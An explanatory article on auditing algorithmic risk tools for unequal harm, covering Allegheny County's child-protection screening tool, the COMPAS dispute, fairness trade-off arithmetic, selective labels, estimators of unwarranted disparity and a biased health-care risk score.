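# Equity audits of algorithmic decision support: whether a tool can reduce unequal harm, and how to measure it in AI systems in use

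## What an equity audit asks of a decision tool

Public agencies use software to help staff decide whom to investigate, detain or assist. A decision support tool gives a person a score, a ranking or advice, and the person makes the decision. Many such tools produce a risk score, a number that ranks people by the predicted chance of a stated outcome, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. An equity audit checks whether a tool changes how harms and benefits fall on different groups, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative matters because if an agency stops using the tool, its staff still have to make the same decisions without it.

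Much of the evidence comes from child protection. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites estimates that about a third of US children come into contact with the system before age 18. Black children are 88% more likely than white children to face an investigation, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care.

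### From the hotline call to the decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool was the first automated risk model in child protection, and other agencies have borrowed from its design.

Suppose a teacher phones to report that a pupil comes to school hungry and unwashed. State staff first classify the report. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate, whatever the tool's score. Most reports allege neglect and go to a county call screener, who can screen each one in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation).

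The screener notes the allegations, looks up the household in the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. The model uses records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, foster care, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth record. It does not use race as an input. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The software converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score in the household.

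The screener sees a notice instead of a number when a score falls at either end of the scale. Under the rules that Allegheny County's human services department set out in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home triggers a "high-risk protocol", which makes investigation the default. A score of 12 or less, where every child is at least 7, triggers a "low-risk protocol", which makes not investigating the default. The county has changed these cutoffs over the years. A screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report, but not to investigate a low-risk one. Reports that trigger neither protocol have no default, and supervisors make the final decision in every case.

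After that, the score has no direct role. An investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The Associated Press reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that parents and their lawyers do not see it either, and that the county resisted when a judge once demanded a family's score. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Staff investigated 44% of them, and in about 5% a child left home within three months.

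The tool also changed the question screeners were answering. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), its designers wanted screening decisions to be based on the risk of future harm to the child, rather than on whether the allegation met the official criteria, as before. A mild complaint can therefore score high if the family has a long file, and an alarming one can score low if the family has no file.

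According to the technical accounts, the model predicts court-ordered removal of a child. Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Removal is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of the outcome of interest, which here is harm. Removals result from decisions by caseworkers and judges, so any bias in those past decisions can enter the score.

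### Two harms that pull against each other

A screener can mistakenly close a report about a child in danger, which can end in the child's death, or send an investigator to a family that gave no cause for it. The second mistake is a form of surveillance, which here means contact with investigators or police that a person did not ask for, and its effects can last. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, told The Markup that she threw up from anxiety at the first visit, in 2021 (*The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, 2025). She was investigated again a year later. The agency found both reports baseless, but she remains in its database, and New York's tool counts past calls towards a family's score.

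Unless staff get better at sorting reports, they can reduce one harm only by increasing the other, because investigating more families means missing fewer children but disturbing more homes. Better sorting could reduce both harms, and there was room for improvement. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, followed its reports for two years and found in 2019 that 13% of those it had investigated led to a child's removal, compared with 8% of those it had closed without investigating. The comparison is rough because an investigation can itself cause or prevent a removal, but it doesn't suggest that staff sorted reports accurately. According to Allegheny County, its screeners before 2016 investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These risk levels are the model's own later estimates, so the comparison somewhat favors the model.

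Disadvantaged groups can suffer more of both harms. Poor families leave more records with public agencies, and Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny's screeners, told the Associated Press that such families would get higher scores than "white middle class folks". Poverty can also look like neglect. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts on the "vague definitions of neglect" and wide discretion that let caseworkers treat families unequally.

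Poverty also appears to raise the real risk of maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that the link is causal. They also cite national figures for 2019, when agencies confirmed maltreatment of 13.8 per 1,000 Black children and 7.8 per 1,000 white children. Critics say the reporting and investigations behind these confirmations are biased, so the figures may overstate the difference. But wherever a group's real risk is higher, an agency that is equally careful with everyone will still miss maltreatment in a larger share of that group's children. And an agency that sends investigators to low-risk families in a poor neighbourhood has fewer left for the children there who are in danger.

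A disparity is a difference between groups in some rate, so it does not by itself prove unfair treatment. An unwarranted disparity is a difference in treatment between people of different groups who have the same true risk or need. Before Allegheny County used the tool, reports involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a gap of 8.8 to 10.5 points between children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The estimate relies on modelling because nobody can observe that potential directly, but it implies that differences in risk explained little of the gap in screeners' decisions.

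### Score, decision and outcome

The basic measures are easiest to explain with invented numbers. Suppose there are two groups of 600 reported children, and we could later learn which children came to harm.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as high risk | 300 | 200 |
| of whom came to harm | 120 (40%) | 80 (40%) |
| of whom did not (false positives) | 180 | 120 |
| Tool does not flag | 300 | 400 |
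| of whom came to harm (false negatives) | 30 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 450 unharmed children (40%) | 120 of 480 (25%) |
| False negative rate | 30 of 150 harmed children (20%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

A false positive is a flagged child who would not have come to harm, and a false negative is an unflagged child who does. The tool in the table is calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same observed risk in every group. In both groups, flagged children have a 40% chance of harm and unflagged children have a 10% chance. Yet the share of children flagged differs by 17 percentage points between the groups, Group A has more false positives, and Group B has more false negatives. Measures of fairness often conflict in this way, partly for arithmetical reasons.

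Whether this tool is good for Group A depends on what staff did before they had it. Suppose they had investigated 390 children from Group A and found 90 of the 150 in danger, and investigated 210 from Group B and found 80 of the 120. Group A then had more needless investigations (300 against 130) and more missed children (60 against 40). If staff now follow the flags exactly, needless investigations in Group A fall to 180 and missed children to 30. Group B gains slightly, and the gap in investigation rates shrinks from 30 points to 17.

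If staff had instead previously investigated 240 children from each group, the same flags would create a 17-point gap. An auditor could not tell these two situations apart from the table alone, so they have to compare the flags with the decisions people would have made without the tool.

Those people seldom make decisions without a formal aid. By Allegheny County's count, about two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a set of forms that workers fill in by hand. *Audit Finds Issues with Colorado's Child Welfare Safety and Risk Assessment Tools* (Steffen, 2026) reported that independent auditors found Colorado's caseworkers applying the state's assessment forms inconsistently, so such forms are not a neutral standard.

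Staff do not follow flags exactly, so an audit of the scores and an audit of the decisions can give different results and both be accurate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that between August 2016 and May 2018, Allegheny's scores would have marked for "mandatory" investigation 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect, against 20.8% of white children. According to the Associated Press, they also found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, and that the share of Black families under investigation did not change after the tool was introduced. The county called the finding about scores "hypothetical". Allegheny County DHS and the Carnegie Mellon researchers each later disputed parts of the news story. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using more years of data, conclude that the racial gap in investigations narrowed once screeners had the tool, though two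 of the three researchers on that study built it.

An equity audit should also examine what happens to people after the decision, such as an injury, a child's removal from home, useful help, or months of fear that lead to nothing. Equal investigation rates would still leave unequal harm if investigations protected the children of one group and only disrupted the families of another. Agencies rarely check these outcomes. New York's child protection agency told The Markup that it had not studied how its tool's extra reviews affect case outcomes, and that an experiment was not feasible. Larimer County, Colorado, did run a randomised trial, but a February 2026 revision of the study weakened its equity findings.

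Outcomes are also hard to audit because when a screener closes a report, nobody learns what an investigation would have led to. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is visible only for people who were treated in a certain way. Oregon's developers responded by training two models, one on investigated reports to predict removal and one on closed reports to predict a later investigation. Each model still learned only from the reports that screeners had placed in its group. No agency can fill in the table above from its own files, so auditors have to estimate the missing cells.

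### Where agencies use the tools, and where they gave them up

The ACLU reported in 2021 that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered predictive tools for child protection and at least 11 had deployed them. Allegheny County was still using its tool in autumn 2026. In 2024, Allegheny officials listed Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado among the users of such tools. Douglas County had started with a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Los Angeles County has a different kind of model, intended for closer supervision of high-risk investigations that are already open, according to LA DCFS's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026). The county launched it in 2021 and said in 2024, after a pilot, that it had found no increase in racial bias.

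New York City's main tool is also used after the screening decision. In the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the Administration for Children's Services lists six tools in use during 2025. The oldest, from 2018, ranks open investigations on day 10 by the predicted chance that the agency will confirm physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. A quality assurance unit then reviews about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, starting with the highest-ranked. Neither that unit nor the investigators see the scores. The Markup had reported that the model used 279 variables, including neighbourhood and mother's age, and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014; the agency has since retrained it on investigations from 2012 to 2022. Another of the six tools helps pick families for 100 housing vouchers, where the harm is being passed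 over.

Oregon stopped using its hotline tool at the end of June 2022. It had done more than most to make its scores fair, setting different cutoffs for different racial groups so that errors would fall more evenly. Officials told staff that dropping the tool would reduce disparities, but Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, could not get the department to say which disparities or why. Under Structured Decision Making, which replaced the tool, hotline staff decide whether a report contains an allegation of child abuse and how fast to respond. This again raises the older question about the allegation itself. In 2025, according to Walker and Miller (2026) in *Keeping Children Safe*, staff sent 47,298 of 97,058 reports for assessment, or 49%. The share was 51% in 2018, so it has hardly changed, and these totals don't show whether investigations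 now fall more fairly.

Illinois also dropped a tool. California tested one for three years and dropped it after a state report concluded that it would not make children safer and could add to racial bias. New Zealand's government scrapped a plan by the researchers who later built Allegheny's model, and the minister in charge objected that "these are children, not lab rats".

Supporters point to the workload. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny's human services department, said that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Federal officials have moved towards her view. The US Administration for Children and Families published a brief in March 2026 on the opportunities of predictive risk modelling, according to FREOPP, a think tank that favours the tools. Opponents object to the data and to the system that produced it. Defector's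 *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) argues that a model trained on past investigations makes old prejudice look technical and treats past surveillance of a family as a reason for more. In an internal audit, the New York agency conceded that its training data probably held "some implicit and systemic biases", but found that the model identified harmful cases better than the agency's earlier rules of thumb.

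They also disagree about whether to tell families their scores, which no measurement of disparity would settle. Dalton opposes telling parents, fearing that families would stop asking for services that leave a record. Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer County, told the Associated Press that it would be "unethical not to share the score with families".

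## What fairness measures can and cannot show

The tool in the table of invented data above was calibrated, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the unharmed children in one group and 25% in the other. A real risk score with the same pattern started the field's best-known dispute about fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe, predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had flagged Black people as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated white people as low risk more often than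 Black people.

Northpointe disputed ProPublica's analysis and pointed to a different measure. Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk went on to reoffend about equally often, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica tested COMPAS for calibration, and it passed. Calibration compares the groups' reoffending rates at each score, while predictive parity compares the rates for everyone above a cutoff. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity if the people above the cutoff in one group tend to have higher scores than those in the other.

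Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides had their facts right. Among 6,150 of the Broward defendants, COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at cutoffs of 4 and above on its ten-point scale, but its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cutoffs. Arithmetic ties these quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

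The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend or come to harm. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| | Base rate 0.30 | Base rate 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
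| People who come to harm | 300 | 150 |
| of whom the tool flags 70% | 210 | 105 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 350 | 175 |
| False positives | 140 | 70 |
| People who do not come to harm | 700 | 850 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.2% |

The first group has twice as many people at risk, so it gets twice as many correct flags and, at the same PPV, twice as many wrong ones. Those wrong flags are also spread over fewer unharmed people.

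A designer could force the false positive rate down to 8.2% in both groups, but another measure would then differ between the groups. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 71% of the people at risk in the first group instead of 30%. If the tool still missed only 30%, a flag would mean a 78% chance of harm in the first group and a 60% chance in the second, and staff would have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the person's group.

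In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in error rates at a cutoff of 7.

The conflict arises even without a cutoff. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a version for the scores themselves. Let x be the average score of people who do not come to harm and y the average score of people who do. Suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. If the score is also calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people harmed, so (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the group's base rate. When the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

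How much this matters in practice depends on the outcome an agency chooses to predict. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) used calls to Allegheny County's hotline to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. That happened in 24% of cases involving Black children and 27% of those involving white children, and error rates differed only slightly. The base rates also come from official records. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded rate of reoffending is too high, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to the inflated rate.

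Unequal error rates cause unequal harm only through what happens to people after they are flagged. Chouldechova analysed a policy that gives flagged defendants a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between two groups equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If flagged defendants spent 30 days in jail and others spent none, non-reoffenders in the first group above would spend on average 3.5 more days in jail than those in the second. If a flag brought help instead, the same gap would benefit the first group.

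### Outcomes nobody sees

These calculations assume that an auditor can count the people who came to harm. The selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues named in 2017, usually makes that impossible. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where if a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have missed a hearing.

Allegheny County's developers had the same gap in their data for reports that screeners closed. They had 76,964 records, one for each child in each report, but could train and test their models only on the 46,503 that screeners had sent for investigation, although the tool scores every report (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). Some of the closed reports may have involved harm, since 53% of the children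 whose reports screeners closed before the tool was introduced were reported again within two years. But a new report is weak evidence of harm, and the county concluded that many of these new reports did not merit its involvement.

Outcomes are missing mainly for cases where staff did not act but the software would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company's records showed whether people repaid when loan officers had approved them and the model would have refused, but there was no repayment to check when officers had refused someone the model would have approved. Similarly, in child protection, an auditor can look at what happened to families whom staff investigated and the tool would have left alone, but not to families whom staff left alone and the tool would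 have investigated. The tool would impose new surveillance on this second group.

An agency can always compute the share of each group that a tool flags, even when outcomes are missing. Error rates require outcomes, and the simplest approach is to use only the cases where they are known. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this approach naive. Screeners do not choose those cases at random. If they investigate white families only when the allegation is alarming, but Black families for less serious allegations too, the investigated families differ between the two groups, so error rates computed from them are not comparable.

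Choosing an outcome that is visible for everyone, such as a new report within six months, avoids the missing data but creates another problem, because the agency's decision may have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a school that uses a model to predict who will fail an exam without a tutor. Suppose 30 of 100 boys and 30 of 100 girls would fail, and the model identifies all of them correctly. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and 20 of the boys at risk get a tutor and pass. The records now show that 90 boys passed, including 20 the model had predicted would fail, for an apparent false positive rate of 22%. The rate for girls is zero. A standard audit would conclude that the model was biased against boys, even though it made no mistakes.

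Coston and colleagues found the same effect in more than 30,000 Allegheny hotline calls. They wanted to know each child's risk of a new report if nobody investigated. For closed reports, the records show this directly. For investigated reports they had to estimate it, using a "doubly robust" method that averages the following quantity over all reports:

s(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − s(X))

Here s(X) is the predicted risk without an investigation, given the information X on file. Y is 1 if a new report followed and 0 otherwise, T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 otherwise, and π(X) is the estimated chance that staff would investigate such a report. The last part of the formula is zero for investigated reports. For reports closed without an investigation, it is the prediction error, with more weight on the kinds of report that staff usually investigate, because these closed reports also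 have to represent the similar ones that were investigated. The estimate is correct if either the risk model or the model of staff decisions is correct.

The correction reversed the conclusion about racial fairness. A standard check suggested that a model predicting a family's risk if no one investigated was badly calibrated by race, because staff had investigated Black families more often and the investigations had lowered the rate of new reports. With the correction, the model was well calibrated for both groups. A rival model trained on raw outcomes rated families as low-risk when intervention had made them safe. If staff had investigated only the half of reports that this rival model ranked highest, they would have closed without investigation nearly half of the very high-risk cases that had ended in a child's removal.

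All this depends on the untestable assumption that the file contains everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the child's risk. The assumption fails if, for example, a screener investigates because the caller sounded frightened but doesn't record that. A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of answers consistent with the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which would let an auditor test whether a less discriminatory algorithm was available. Applications to real data are still in progress.

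Randomising whether decision-makers see the software's advice is a better way to compare decisions made with and without it, as Ben-Michael and colleagues propose in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Suppose judges see the advice for 1,000 defendants and not for another 1,000, and release 700 from each set. Of those released, 80 reoffend in the set with advice and 100 in the set without. We don't need to know how many defendants would reoffend if released, because randomisation makes that number about the same in both sets. The judges with advice must therefore have detained about 20 more of these people and, since they detained 300 from each set, about 20 fewer who would not have reoffended.

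This works only if the advice affects outcomes solely through the decision. It would fail, for example, if judges who saw a low score also attached fewer conditions to a defendant's release. The trial also compares people who have advice with people who don't. D'Amour explains that the trial can therefore give only a range for software acting alone, and that the range widens with the share of people whom judges detained but the software would have released. Simulations of algorithmic bail decisions face the same difficulty.

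### Comparing people with the same risk

An auditor who wants to know whether staff treat groups unequally needs to compare people with the same risk, but can observe that risk only in part. Auditors usually adjust the gap between groups for whatever the records contain, such as a defendant's criminal history. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) explains why this can overstate or understate discrimination. If the records leave out real differences in risk, some of the remaining gap may be justified. But if police have stopped Black people more often, Black defendants have longer records for the same conduct, and a judge who relies on those records will treat equally risky people differently. Adjusting for criminal history then removes part of the discrimination the auditor set out to measure.

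The alternative is to estimate the unwarranted disparity directly. For the decision to investigate a report, the calculation starts with two gaps:

- Δ₀ = the investigation rate for Black children who would be safe at home, minus the rate for white children who would be safe at home
- Δ₁ = the investigation rate for Black children who would face maltreatment at home, minus the rate for white children who would face it

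The overall figure weights them by μ, the share of all reported children who would face maltreatment if they stayed at home:

Unwarranted disparity = (1 − μ) × Δ₀ + μ × Δ₁

Nobody can sort all the children into these categories. But Arnold and colleagues found that the only missing information an auditor needs is each racial group's average risk, which the auditor can estimate when cases reach decision-makers more or less at random.

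The researchers start by imagining a bail judge who releases everyone. Cases are assigned to judges at random, so this judge's Black defendants would resemble all Black defendants, and the share who miss court or are arrested again would be the average risk for the group. No such judge exists, but some judges release far more people than others. For each race, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fit a line through the points, and read off the misconduct rate where the line reaches a release rate of 100%.

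The remaining numbers come from subtraction. Suppose a hotline receives reports about 1,000 Black children, staff close 400 of the reports without investigation, and 40 of those 400 children later suffer maltreatment. If the estimated average risk is 13%, 130 of the 1,000 children were at risk, so the other 90 must be among the 600 whose families staff investigated. Staff therefore investigated 69% of the children at risk (90 of 130) and 59% of those not at risk (510 of 870). The same calculation for white children gives the rates to compare with these.

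Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who appeared in the same courts at the same times. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points. Differences in risk therefore explained just over a third of the original gap, and unequal treatment accounted for the rest.

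Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, applied the method to child protection in Michigan, where the hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest. They measured maltreatment by whether a child left at home was the subject of another investigation within six months. That outcome is missing only for children in foster care, so their imaginary decision-maker is a "supremely negligent" screener whose calls never lead to a removal. In 206,570 calls, the estimated risk was 12.9% for Black children and 14.1% for white children. Yet among children with the same risk, calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children, a gap equal to 55% of the average placement rate of 2%. Screeners' decisions accounted for 13% to 19% of that gap and investigators' decisions for the rest.

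Adjusting for the case records would have understated the unwarranted disparity in investigators' placement decisions. The adjusted gap was 1.0 point, while the estimated unwarranted disparity was 1.7 points.

The Michigan disparity was concentrated among children who would face maltreatment at home. In that group, 7.9% of Black children and 3.9% of white children entered foster care. Among children who would be safe at home, the gap was about half a percentage point and not clearly different from zero. Baron and colleagues suggest that the system may be failing to protect white children in danger, rather than removing too many Black children who are safe. They cite earlier research in Michigan in which placement reduced later maltreatment and criminal convictions for children in borderline cases. Their suggestion depends on those benefits, which may not hold in other states. But it shows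 why an agency cannot tell from a disparity alone whether to intervene less in one group or more in the other.

The estimates require several assumptions. Cases must reach decision-makers as if at random. The Michigan data support this assumption, because the characteristics of children and calls did not predict how strict their screener was. The fitted line must also hold beyond the observed cases. It extends only a little beyond them in Michigan, where many screeners' calls almost never lead to foster care, but further in New York, where judges release 73% of defendants on average. Baron and colleagues also calculated results without fitting a line, assuming first that every child in foster care would have been safe at home and then that none would. The disparity in screening stayed at about 5 points, and the disparity in investigators' placements stayed between 1.2 and 2.1.

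A more doubtful assumption is that screeners and investigators affect later maltreatment only through foster care. An investigation might frighten parents into changing their behaviour or add to the family's stress. The researchers found no clear sign that an investigation changed the risk, but their test was too imprecise to rule out an effect of several points. When they dropped the assumption for investigators, they still found a disparity of 0.9 to 1.5 points.

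Finally, a new investigation is a proxy outcome. If teachers and doctors report Black families more readily, the measured risk for Black children is too high, and the method understates the disparity. Recording a Black child as white also makes the gap look smaller, and *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) develops ways to estimate the effect of such errors. Even a perfect estimate of zero would mean only that this agency added no disparity to any already caused by police, landlords and employers.

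Where assignment is not random, ranges can still be useful. Baron, Doyle and colleagues used them on national data in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024) and again found that Black children were placed in foster care at higher rates than white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Rittenhouse and colleagues used the Michigan approach to estimate the disparity in Allegheny County's screening before the tool was introduced.

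### Why small groups need large trials

A randomised trial needs few of these assumptions to test whether a tool changed a disparity. But showing that a tool works differently for different groups may take a far larger trial than showing that it works.

Suppose a trial has N people, half of them in each arm, and the outcome has variance σ² in every group and arm. The estimated effect of the tool is a difference between two averages of N/2 people, so its variance is 4σ²/N. If the smaller group makes up a share s of the trial, the estimated effect in that group has variance 4σ²/(sN), and the estimated effect in the larger group has variance 4σ²/((1 − s)N). The change in disparity is the difference between these two effects, so its variance is the sum of theirs, 4σ²/N × 1/(s(1 − s)). The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is the square root of the variance,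 so it is 1/√(s(1 − s)) times as large for the change in disparity as for the overall effect.

| Smaller group's share | Standard error, compared with the overall effect | Sample needed to detect an effect of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 3.6% | 5.4 times | 29 times |

The last row resembles the Colorado trial, where Black children made up 4% of those involved with the child protection system, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. In Allegheny County, more than half of reports involve a Black child, so the penalty is near its minimum, but the county did not randomize the rollout of its tool.

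Researchers would normally regard an overall effect three standard errors from zero as solid. But if the smaller group makes up 3.6% of the trial, and the tool's true effects on the two groups differ by as much as that overall effect, the difference will be only about 0.6 times its own standard error. It will probably not be statistically significant, and that result would not be evidence that the tool affects both groups equally.

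Even a statistically significant difference between the groups can be misleading, because the estimate would have to be 3.5 times as large as the overall effect to pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The true difference could be that large, but if it is modest, only estimates greatly exaggerated by chance will pass.

The rule is approximate, and the required numbers change if the outcome is rarer or more variable in one group, or if one worker handles many of the cases. Even then, enrolling more families from the majority would hardly help, because the smaller group, with a 3.6% share, contributes about 96% of the variance. The trial would have to run until enough of the smaller group's families had come through the hotline, or combine its data with data from trials elsewhere.

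## Audits of a tool's scores and design using past records

Most audits of decision tools use past records instead of a trial. The auditors take cases an agency has already handled, run the tool on them or look up the scores it gave, and compare the results for different groups. If they have the model, they can also alter one part of it and see which scores change. None of this puts anyone at risk, and an agency can do it before using the tool on anyone.

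### When a score predicts the wrong thing

The best-known audit of this kind concerned a tool for giving out help. US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score with a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Scores above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and doctors had to consider everyone above the 55th.

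The main test compared how ill Black and white patients were at the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The Black patients' diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure were also more severe. But the score looked fair when Obermeyer and colleagues compared medical bills. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients cost $34,059.

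The score did not use race, and it was well calibrated for cost because its maker had trained it to predict cost. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than White patients' care. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to Black patients' lower trust in doctors and doctors' worse treatment of them.

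As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $10,000 of spending on a white patient and $8,000 on a Black patient. A perfect forecast of $40,000 then means four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. More generally, if a group generates k units of the recorded outcome for each unit of real need, a score of s corresponds to a need of s/k. Two groups with different values of k have different needs at the same score, and forecasting the recorded outcome more accurately won't change that.

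In child protection, a proxy outcome can lead to extra surveillance of some families. If caseworkers remove children of one group more readily than others at the same level of danger, a tool that predicts removal will overstate the danger to that group's children.

In one of two estimates of how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is not an estimate of the effect of retraining the software on a better measure of need, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and only ever replaced white patients with Black ones.

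For the second estimate, the researchers trained two new models on the same data, one to predict cost and the other to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs, and 26.7% of the 3% with the most predicted illness. The illness model's top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's. So a hospital could have nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost.

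According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the tool's maker confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined cost and health. On one measure, this removed more than four fifths of the bias.

Predicting cost was at least defensible, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a weaker reason for choosing an outcome to predict. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a national childhood alert system in 2019 and 2020, in a Latin American country that they are not allowed to name. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables and gives local childhood offices a monthly list, with alerts for children at or above the 95th percentile of risk.

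Officials presented the score as a child's risk of vulnerability, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. The auditors found that the developers chose this outcome because the model could predict it better than the other four candidates. Many children suffer severe abuse of their rights but never enter such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore ranks children by how closely they resemble the agency's past cases, and can miss the kinds of children the agency has tended to overlook.

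The system's published measure of accuracy was also misleading. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.94, which means that the model had a 94% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later separated than to a randomly chosen child who was not. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were separated, and the model flagged 73% of them at the score that triggers an alert.

Those figures imply that of 10,000 children, about 30 would enter a separation programme. If the alerts cover exactly the top 5%, the system would flag 500 children, including 22 of those 30. It would miss the other 8 and flag 478 who were not separated. A caseworker who hears "94%" would not guess these numbers. Some of the 478 may well need help, but the agency's records cannot show which ones.

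### How design choices change the scores

After choosing an outcome, developers still have to decide which records to use and how to present the result. The Latin American developers deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous. To compare groups, the auditors divided each group's rate of high-risk predictions by a reference rate. This disparity ratio was still 1.0 for indigenous children and 0.78 for others. Leaving out the variable had mainly made the difference harder to monitor.

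Age and family records made a larger difference. The ratio was 0.77 for children up to age 3 and 1.8 for those aged 14 to 17. It was 2.2 for children whose records contained information about the mother and 0.35 for those whose records contained information about the father. The auditors criticised the model's use of 40 variables describing mothers and 15 describing fathers as treating mothers as the source of risk. Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.

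These ratios compare predictions and do not measure errors. Teenagers may in fact enter separation programmes more often than toddlers, and a record of the father may indicate that two parents share the care. The auditors' findings about missing data are harder to attribute to real differences in risk. Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, but many migrant children have no national identification number, so the state holds fewer records about them. A low score for such a child may reflect only a lack of records. The developers also excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without parental information when they trained and tested the model, yet the system scored these children every month.

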